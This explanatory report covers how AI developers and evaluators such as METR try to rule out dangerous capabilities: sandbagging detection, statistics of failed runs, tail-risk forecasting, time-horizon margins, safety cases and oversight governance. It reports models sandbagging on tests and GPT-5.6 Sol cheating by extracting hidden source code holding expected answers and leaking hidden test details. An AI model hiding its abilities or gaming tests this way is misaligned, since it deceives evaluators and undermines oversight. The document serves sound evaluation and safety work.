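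The investigators first spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labeling all three normal models as sandbaggers. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, still worse than guessing.

Nevertheless, after fine-tuning on a single correct example of the test task, every sandbagging model showed its full ability. The investigators still did badly at identifying the sandbaggers because the same training sometimes improved the normal models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

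This confusion matters less for a rule-out, because the developer needs to know how well the model can do, and a higher score is informative whether the model was hiding its ability or hadn't understood the task. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples of the test to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any.

The method requires correct examples of the particular task, because training against refusals, or on tasks where the model wasn't sandbagging, did not restore the hidden performance. Someone can write a correct answer to a question about a failed experiment, but perhaps can't describe a new method that no expert has found. The contest also used only tasks with clear answers, and both sandbagging models came from the same base model. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might resist retraining better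 than one that had learned to respond to a password.

### How much elicitation is enough

Better elicitation reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability. Outside testers often have a couple of weeks with a model, while attackers can share methods and keep trying for as long as it is available. OpenAI describes its evaluation results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, more fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more. To rule out a dangerous ability, developers need some confidence about the upper bound, and each serious attempt that fails to raise the score adds a little to that confidence.

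The work is expensive, however, and can take so long that the developer has replaced the model before the results are ready. Testers may also give the model help that no realistic attacker could provide. A novice with basic laboratory training, for example, is unlikely to build a custom training set or coordinate 64 agents. Results obtained with such help could lead a developer to restrict a model that poses little danger.

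Anthropic chose to count only widely accessible techniques. This is a sensible limit for misuse by outsiders, though a method that is confidential today may be in a free software package next year. Whether the limit is sensible also depends on how well the developer protects the model. Someone who can only send prompts has fewer options than a thief with the weights, who can fine-tune the model without the developer noticing.

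For automated AI research, the developer is the realistic user, so its tests should use the best methods its researchers have, including confidential ones.

Testers checking for sandbagging should be free to use training methods that no outside attacker could afford. A model that hides an ability from testers may still use it later, without anyone having to draw it out.

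## Calculating how far below the threshold a model is

Once testers believe they have seen the best a model can do, they still have to calculate how far below the threshold it is. They have run only a limited number of tests, an attacker may get more out of the model than they did, and abilities will grow before the next tests. The margin has to cover all three uncertainties, so testers need at least a rough number for each.

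### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in every one of n independent runs. If its true chance of success is p, it will fail all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 60 failed runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's success rate is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same answer. A single success among the 60 would raise the bound to 7.7%.

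An attacker can keep trying, and with a 4.9% chance of success per run, ten tries would produce at least one success 39% of the time. To get the ten-try figure down to 5%, testers would need about 585 failures in a row, which is expensive if the task is long. In 2023 Anthropic budgeted up to about $1,000 of computation for each attempt at its autonomy tests, so 585 attempts at a single task could cost $585,000.

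Anthropic planned to give a model ten tries at each task and count the task as passed if the model succeeded at least once, because someone could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher with little effort. The alarm would go off if the model passed at least half the tasks. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten tries at a task about 35% of the time. With the five sample tasks in the policy, a model with a 10% success rate on each would fail to set off the alarm about 23% of the time.

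The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 60 runs were ten repeats of each of six tasks. A model that fails a task because it lacks some piece of knowledge will probably fail every repeat for the same reason. If repeats always agree, the 60 runs contain no more information than six, and the upper bound is 39%. The bound then applies to the share of similar tasks that the model can do, and an attacker whose task was one of them would succeed on the first try.

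Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Survey statisticians deal with the same problem by calculating an effective number of runs:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats per task, and ρ measures how closely repeats agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If ρ is 0.5, the 60 runs are equivalent to about 11 independent runs, and the bound is 24%. But when every run fails, testers can't calculate ρ from the results, so they have to estimate it from easier tasks or assume the worst case, where ρ is 1. They usually learn more from a new task than from another repeat of an old one.

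### Forecasting rare successes

Testers who only count failures need about 30,000 in a row to show that a success rate is below 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that can estimate probabilities of about that size from only 500 samples. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They collect answers from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

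For example, suppose half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the weights of those harmful answers average 1 in 5,000. The original model's rate of harmful answers is then about 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. This estimate will be too low if the original model can produce kinds of harmful answers that the unsafe version almost never gives.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem that a developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to people who send billions. Even if no test prompt produces a harmful answer, some are more likely to produce one than others, and the most effective prompt in a million will probably be more effective than the best in a thousand. Jones and colleagues therefore measured each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer and studied how the highest probabilities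 rise as the number of prompts grows.

Researchers have found that the logarithm of the top prompts' success probabilities tends to follow a power law. Suppose the best 1% of prompts each have at least a 10^−6 chance of working, and the best 0.1% at least a 10^−4 chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be 2.67 for the best prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the best in 100,000. The best prompt in 100,000 would then work about 1.7% of the time, although a test that tried each of 1,000 prompts once would probably have found nothing.

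Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the success probability of the most effective prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten best.

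These forecasts assume that the prompts people send after release come from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than they predict. Both methods also measure how often a model gives a harmful answer, which depends on its refusals as well as its knowledge. Testers could apply them to a version without refusal training, but mainly for short answers whose probability they can calculate. A task like breaking into a network is harder to measure this way because a model can do it in too many ways for anyone to list.

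For long tasks, testers can measure how often a model gets each step right. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Testers who counted only finished tasks would see a sudden jump that they could have predicted by tracking the steps.

### The margin as a product

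A rule-out also has to allow for attackers with better methods and for progress before the next assessment. A simple way to include both is to multiply:

projected ability = upper estimate of present ability × elicitation allowance × growth before the next test

The elicitation allowance is a factor that accounts for how much more an attacker might get out of the model than the testers did, for instance with better tools. The rule-out holds if the projected ability is still below the threshold.

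The calculation needs a scale on which doubling makes sense. A time horizon is more suitable than a percentage score, because a score of 60% can't double. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Suppose a developer decides that its safeguards will be inadequate once a model reaches a time horizon of 40 hours. The upper estimate for its current model is 4.5 hours, and its engineers think an attacker could at most double that, to 9 hours. If time horizons double every four months, the projection after six months is 9 × 2^(6/4), or 25.5 hours, and the rule-out holds. After nine months it is 9 × 2^(9/4), or 42.8 hours, and the rule-out fails.

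The projection reaches 40 hours at about 8.6 months, so the developer must finish its next assessment before then. The table shows how this deadline changes with the assumptions.

| Elicitation allowance | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no allowance) | 9.5 months | 12.6 months | 22.1 months |
| 2 | 6.5 months | 8.6 months | 15.1 months |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 4.6 months | 8.1 months |

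Each doubling of the allowance for how far an attacker could extend the model's time horizon brings the deadline forward by one doubling time, and this allowance is usually the number with the least evidence behind it. If the doubling time is four months and the engineers can't tell whether an attacker would double the time horizon or quadruple it, they don't know whether their finding will last eight months or four.

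Multiplying several cautious figures can make the result too cautious, since the worst cases rarely all happen together. The calculation may also count some progress twice, because part of the past growth in time horizons came from better tools and prompts. But the errors can also share a cause, since testers with poor methods will underestimate what the model can do now and may also underestimate what better methods would add.

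Developers can't yet do this calculation for biological weapons, where no scale like the time horizon exists. The first factor could be the upper limit from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which models might have made novices up to 2.62 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. But one trial doesn't show how quickly that number grows between model generations.

### The same model or its successor

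The right growth rate depends on which models the rule-out is meant to cover. If it covers only the tested model, the rate should include only gains from better tools, prompts and fine-tuning. If it also covers that model's successors, the rate should also include gains from larger training runs and better algorithms.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that these sources of progress had together increased effective scale about 35x a year between 2018 and 2024, with 4.2x from more training compute, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from post-training enhancements. The 3x figure was an informal estimate. On a logarithmic scale, post-training enhancements account for a little under a third of the growth.

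If they make up the same share of growth in time horizons, the model in the example would reach only 12.4 hours after six months, and would take about 28 months to reach 40 hours. A developer can use this slower rate only if it tests every successor before anyone can use or steal it. If staff are already working with the next model while the testers are still preparing, the 28-month figure applies only to the older model, which no longer matters much.

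### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy measured the margin in effective compute. It set a sixfold buffer below the level of real concern and required a test after every fourfold increase. If a model fell just short of the buffer in one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next, leaving room for a further 1.5-fold increase while testing took place. At a growth rate of 35x a year, that increase takes about six weeks.

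To establish such a buffer, a developer has to know how much effective compute a model needs to set off the alarm and how much it needs to become dangerous. The developer can measure the first by testing models of different sizes, but can't measure the second until somebody has trained a dangerous model. Anthropic set its pass mark at half the autonomy tasks to create the buffer, but its policy included no calculation connecting that mark to a factor of six.

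In its October 2024 review, Anthropic said it had not explicitly designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

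The company dropped the buffer in its revised policy. This was more honest than keeping a number that nobody could defend, but it made a shrinking margin harder for outsiders to notice. A company could instead publish a rough buffer, with a wide range and the assumptions behind it, so that readers could see whether the range had moved closer to the threshold since the last model.

### METR's margin for GPT-5

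METR has come closest to calculating a margin in public. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, run a model on the tasks, and fit a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

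METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. (The invented example uses the top of this interval.) OpenAI's earlier model o3 had a time horizon of about an hour and a half.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to significantly mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or copy itself and survive without human help. These conclusions held "with some margin", and METR expected them to remain true after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

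The time horizon alone could not support this, so METR also looked for signs that the estimate was too low. It found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, and was confident that these failures were real. A monitoring model read the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, although GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test. OpenAI also told METR that it had not suppressed relevant abilities and knew of no technique that would drastically improve the results. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR says these assurances made it more confident that the measurements weren't misleading, but they came from the company whose model it was assessing.

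METR claimed a modest margin, measured in hours. The step from o3 to GPT-5 multiplied the time horizon by 1.5. Another step of that size would take about ten weeks if the time horizon doubles every four months, or about four months if it doubles every seven. The true distance to the danger levels may have been much greater, but METR claimed only that much.

METR also acknowledged that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to take precautions would already have passed.

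### A six-month projection

If a margin is defined as "one more improvement like the last one", readers can't tell when a model will reach the threshold. METR later called this kind of definition circular and switched to measuring margins in calendar time. In November 2025, it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, and projected progress over the following six months.

The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR drew many random samples from its data. From each sample, it estimated the model's time horizon and how quickly OpenAI's models had been improving, then projected the result forward. It started the projections 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which was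 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

Multiplying the separate worst cases gives a higher figure than METR's sampling, which gives less weight to the unlikely combination of a very high starting point and very fast growth. The top of the interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, would grow to almost 20 hours in seven months (five until April plus the 60-day head start) at a four-month doubling time. METR still adopted 20 hours as its conservative limit, after OpenAI had given it confidential information relevant to the projection.

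METR did not add a separate elicitation allowance. It ran the model with two other sets of software, and both appeared to do worse than its own. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance that OpenAI had shared any technique known to make a drastic difference.

METR then had to explain why a 20-hour time horizon would not be dangerous. For automated research, the danger level was a tenfold speed-up. Researchers can't become ten times as fast if they have to spend more than a tenth of their usual time checking an AI system's work, however quickly the system produces it. METR expected checking to remain necessary because a model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail half of 20-hour tasks and more than a fifth of day-long ones.

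It also argued that models do worse in ordinary work than in tests. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, even though they thought the tools had made them faster.

A model with a time horizon below 20 hours can complete some 20-hour tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 30 minutes and a 50% rate at 2 hours 42 minutes. A curve of the form above through both points gives it about a 16% chance of completing a 20-hour task. In METR's tests, some of which used an early version of the model, it failed all five attempts at each of two tasks longer than 20 hours. But a model with a 16% success rate would fail all of ten independent attempts about one time in six, so these failures are compatible with the curve. If an attacker needs only one success, the chance of succeeding at least once in many tries matters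 more than the 50% time horizon.

A few runs also had a large effect on the estimate. METR reviewed 385 runs, found that the model had cheated in 14, and counted those as failures. Counting them as successes would have given a time horizon of about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR also identified seven tasks that were broken or unclear. With those removed and cheating counted as success, the estimate rose to 5 hours 15 minutes and the top of the interval to 17.4 hours.

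METR thought this was still far from concerning, and it had good reason to disqualify obvious cheating. But at a four-month doubling time, 17.4 hours would grow to 20 in less than a month. The way METR scored a few runs could therefore determine whether the projection stayed below its limit.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

Seven months later, that scoring decision made the result unusable. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

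The table shows METR's estimates under each way of treating these attempts, and compares them with the 40-hour threshold from the invented example.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Compared with 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Upper estimate already at the threshold |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Central estimate above it |
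| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Far above it |

METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. An estimate of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, therefore extends the curve far beyond any task the model attempted. Excluding the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so it doesn't solve the problem. The remaining data put almost no cap on the estimate, whose upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

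METR's usual method of counting cheating runs as failures is sensible for comparing models, since a model that steals the answer hasn't done the task. But when the aim is to show that a model is below a danger threshold, this method can make the model look too weak, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting every such run as a success, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's refusals, would be the cautious choice, but it gives an estimate of over 270 hours, which METR considered well outside the range its tasks can measure. It is better to fix the loopholes and run the tasks again, perhaps with clearer instructions, since METR believes that prompt and task wording can affect how often models cheat.

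METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in that area. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

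This was probably the most reasonable conclusion available, but it only places GPT-5.6 Sol near other leading models and doesn't give a margin below the threshold. It can only be as reassuring as the evidence about those other models. The trend is also weak evidence here, because METR's tests are partly meant to detect when a model has broken away from the trend, and the trend itself can't rule that out.

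The result also doesn't clearly show whether the November projection held. GPT-5.6 Sol was below the worst case METR had projected for April (13 hours 25 minutes) under METR's usual scoring, but far above it under either of the other two methods. The comparison is rough under any scoring, because METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime.

METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

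### What the calculation leaves out

A margin applies only to the threats that evaluators chose to assess. METR considered sabotage of AI development when it evaluated GPT-5, but left most of it out of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it had become harder to decide which kinds of sabotage to include. Even if the six-month projection was accurate, it could have missed a model that quietly damaged its developer's safety research. Test results contain no information about untested threats, so a developer can only argue that it has left out no serious threat, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required.

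The calculation can also be precise but based on the wrong skill. METR gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks from its productivity trial. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review, so a time horizon based on automatic tests would have overstated how useful the agent was. A different proxy could understate the danger. For example, a model might plan laboratory projects badly but still be able to explain why an experiment failed. Multiplying its planning score by a generous allowance wouldn't reveal that ability.

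Sudden jumps in capability are the hardest to account for, because the growth factor is based on past progress. In its November projection, METR assumed there would be no exceptional breakthrough in algorithms and no unusually large increase in compute. METR had several years of data on time horizons, but had been using that data to make forecasts for only about eight months.

In the invented case, a new training method that multiplied the time horizon by eight would raise it from 9 hours to 72 in a single release, an increase that would ordinarily take a year. A developer could add another factor for this, but a factor large enough to cover every conceivable breakthrough would make it impossible to show that any model is below the threshold. The developer can instead state how large a jump would still leave the model below the threshold. In this case, that is a factor of 4.4 on the day of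 the test and, six months later, a factor of less than 1.6.

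## Writing the case, deciding on it and having it checked

A calculated margin is reliable only if the threat model, tests and elicitation behind it are sound. The developer has to combine these in a written argument, and someone has to decide whether that argument justifies leaving the safeguards unchanged. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this document a Capability Report. It contained the test results, an argument that the threshold was sufficiently far away, and a recommendation on whether to release the model.

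### The inability argument

Anthropic took some of this process from safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers are supposed to maintain the safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

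*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to AI catastrophes. It uses the term "inability argument" for the claim that a model is too weak to cause one, and illustrates the idea with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe from an infant wherever its owner leaves it, but safe from an adult in jail only while the jail holds. An inability argument treats the model like the infant, so it has to work even if someone removes every restriction on the model, for example by publishing its weights.

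*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed template for a safety case about cyberattacks. It starts with the easiest routes to serious harm, on the same reasoning as an alert line. In the main example, a person with some technical knowledge but no expertise uses the model to attack critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

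The table gives a short version of such an argument, with invented numbers. The main claim is that the model will not bring non-experts up to an apprentice's level in the next six months. The last column shows which part of Anthropic's 2025 requirement each sub-claim addresses.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Anthropic's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| There is no easier route to serious harm | Attack specialists analysed the threats, and a national cybersecurity agency checked their work | Threat model mapping |
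| Someone who can't solve the practice challenges can't carry out the attack | Apprentices solve 60% of 200 realistic challenges, and non-experts with a search engine solve 15% | Evaluations |
| Non-experts with the model do much worse than apprentices | They solve 25% | Evaluations |
| Realistic attackers couldn't get much more from the model | Better tools and fine-tuning raised the result to 30%, and further work added nothing | Elicitation |
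| The result will stay well below 60% until the next test | The previous model brought non-experts to 22%, and the next full assessment is in six months | Forecasting |

The main claim depends on all five sub-claims. If the developer had skipped the elicitation work, the other four sub-claims could still be accurate, but the 25% would measure only what volunteers achieved with the first set of tools. Attackers with better tools might reach 60%, so the argument would no longer support the main claim.

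Without the forecast row, the argument would hold only on the day of the test. Readers also need the comparison between apprentices and non-experts to tell whether 25% is a low score or a worrying one.

Goemans and colleagues treat each sub-claim as either true or false, but suggest that developers could assign each one a probability. A developer that is 90% confident in each of five independent sub-claims can be only 59% confident that all five are true (0.9⁵). To be 90% confident in the whole argument, it would need to be about 98% confident in each sub-claim. If one sub-claim is false, the model may still be harmless, but the argument is no longer a good reason to think so.

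The template also lists reasons the argument might fail, which the safety-case literature calls defeaters. Testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly, so Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the choice. Governments keep some attack methods secret, which could leave gaps in the list of threats unless the developer works with a national agency. A state might also fine-tune the model on a collection of software flaws that the testers can't obtain. The best protection against that is a threshold low enough that an unexpected improvement would not make the model dangerous.

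The argument doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack, because nobody can list them in advance. For these, the template relies on the developer to monitor how people use the model and take it offline if necessary. A developer that has published the weights can't do this, because other people will already have copies.

Clymer and colleagues consider fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best available way to show that a model can't do a task, but they warn that researchers don't yet understand well when it works. The demonstrations may be too few or too similar, or the model may be able to do the task in a way that none of them shows. In the invented case, if fine-tuning didn't improve the model's performance, that would therefore be good evidence of a limit on its ability, but not proof.

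Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes inability as a useful basis for early cases, but not for the long run. Developers will eventually have to argue that a capable model won't be used to cause unacceptable harm.

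### Who makes the decision

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), company specialists draft the Risk Reports. Other staff check the drafts for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models.

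After approving a Risk Report, they must promptly send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. This is the rule in the 2026 policy. The 2025 policy was stricter about timing and required them to inform both bodies of a decision to release a model before going ahead.

The newer policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report only if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. They don't have to approve an argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

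Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. These rules help only if some employees who read the report know enough to recognise a bad argument and are willing to challenge it.

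Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named several internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, that could approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold.

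Governments don't necessarily hear about a successful rule-out. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, but not if it concluded that ASL-2 was enough. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with. Under either policy, a mistaken rule-out would also leave the government without a warning.

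### The conflict of interest

All three companies judge their own models, and each has a commercial interest in the result. If a company can't rule out a dangerous ability, it may have to delay a product or pay for stronger security. That interest can affect the outcome even if everyone is honest. Staff choose the tests, decide when to stop improving the prompts, and judge whether a score is worrying. Slight optimism at each step could add up to a wrong conclusion.

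Developers can't hand the whole judgment to outsiders, because they know the most about how they trained the model and how to get the best performance from it. Anthropic has a third party check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. This review doesn't assess whether the company's conclusions were right, so a company could pass such a review even after approving a poor argument.

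Another approach is to have someone argue against the developer's case. In his 2009 report on the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would concentrate on what might go wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both. Independent specialists would write the risk case, and a regulator would weigh it against the developer's safety case.

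Clymer and colleagues want experts to put at least as much effort into the risk case as into the safety case, and they suggest that regulators pay for it. Anthropic promises in its 2026 policy that its own staff will put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. This is useful, but an employee who finds a serious flaw still creates a problem for their own employer.

### Published reports and their critics

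People outside the company usually have to rely on its published reports. Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results indicated safety, especially in biology and cybersecurity (*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, 2025).

Google DeepMind, for instance, concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet reliably help people through the key stages of making a weapon. The company mentioned open-ended expert testing but gave results only from six multiple-choice tests. It didn't compare the scores with human performance or state what result would have changed its conclusion. In the invented argument, the equivalent would be reporting the 25% without the results for apprentices and non-experts.

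OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the company's four biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why it judged that its models were only close to giving novices meaningful help. In cybersecurity, OpenAI said its models didn't succeed often enough at professional-level challenges to be dangerous. One of its systems, Deep Research, solved 70% of those challenges, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been high enough.

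Anthropic couldn't rule out dangerous biological abilities in Claude Opus 4, but concluded that the smaller Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was the weaker model, but this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, because both models could have been above it. Anthropic had also said, when reporting on an earlier model, that it no longer considered one of its biology tests valid for ruling out dangerous abilities. In its next report, it stated that the new models scored below the threshold on that test and left out the warning.

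Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation:

| Developer | Published result | Result with a different method |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, one set of cybersecurity tests | 5% | 100%, when other researchers improved the elicitation |
| Google DeepMind, its only test of AI research | About 0.15 | About 0.72, when the company counted several attempts |
| Anthropic, part of a test of AI research | 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.51 for the same model, when METR ran the test |

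In Anthropic's own tests, Sonnet 3.7 improved on Sonnet 3.6 by only 0.03. The difference between Anthropic's and METR's scores was ten times as large, so the scores depended far more on who ran the test than on which of the two models they tested. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but it didn't explain the gap.

Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how common such large errors were. A poorly explained conclusion can also be true. He accepted that Google DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest that its model was safe, and that Meta's model wasn't dangerous. But Meta's tests couldn't have shown this, since they missed nearly everything the model could do.

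Companies could fix part of the problem with little effort by explaining how they interpret each result and what results would have changed their conclusions. OpenAI has since done some of this, for example by publishing cutoffs for several of its biology tests of GPT-6 Astra. Better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort, as Stein-Perlman acknowledged.

### Reporting standards and secrecy

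Researchers have proposed standards for what these reports should contain. One of them, STREAM, was published in August 2025 and covers chemical and biological tests. Under this standard, developers should explain what each test measures, how they ran it, and how the result affected their decision. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM and found areas where developers disclosed little.

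*Audit Cards* (2025) adds that readers need to know who did the testing. Most of the reports it analysed left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. Without this information, a reader can't tell a thorough independent investigation from a few days of testing by a company that depends on the developer for work.

Developers reply that they can't publish everything. Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or personal privacy, or avoid helping someone cause harm. It keeps a confidential list of the specific weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. In 2025 it planned to share this list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to disclose each redaction, and it aims to give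 a brief reason.

Concern about hazardous detail is a good reason to withhold test questions and descriptions of particular weapons. But publishing the number of questions, the experts' average score and the level of concern would give an attacker little help. Commercial secrecy is a better reason for withholding forecasts, since an estimate of how quickly abilities will grow could reveal a company's plans for its next model. The company can still show such material to a reviewer who agrees to keep it confidential.

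### When outsiders review the argument

A review of the argument is different from the outside testing that SecureBio and other organisations do. The reviewers read the developer's case and judge whether the evidence supports it. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic must obtain such a review only if a Risk Report meets two conditions:

- It covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research.
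- The public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that this is the case.

This rule has a serious gap for rule-outs. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the first condition isn't met, so the company doesn't have to let anyone review the mistake. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to close this gap by requesting a review of any Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the Trust didn't request one for the August 2026 report, and thinks it should at least request one next time.

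When Anthropic holds a full review, it must choose experts in testing for dangerous capabilities, and the trust has to approve them. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be family members, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams that depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income and reputation.

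The reviewers see everything in the report that Anthropic can legally share. They comment on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. They receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic hopes future reviews will be finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but the two executives might still make their decision before the reviews are finished.

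METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. METR (2025) examined the unredacted text of a trial report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2025) explained that METR and an internal team had also judged whether the redactions were appropriate, and that the company had edited the report in response to their comments. So a review can improve an argument even when the reviewer accepts its conclusion.

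In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that some parts of the report needed more analysis. METR then reviewed a revised version, received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public report.

METR objected more strongly to a different report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research in any field. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic shared additional unpublished material and planned changes to the text, but METR reached the same conclusion in its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic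 Risk Report*.

METR objected to the argument, and its objection does not by itself mean that the risk was high. But the developer has the burden of proof, and Anthropic's policy does not require the company to change a decision after a critical review.

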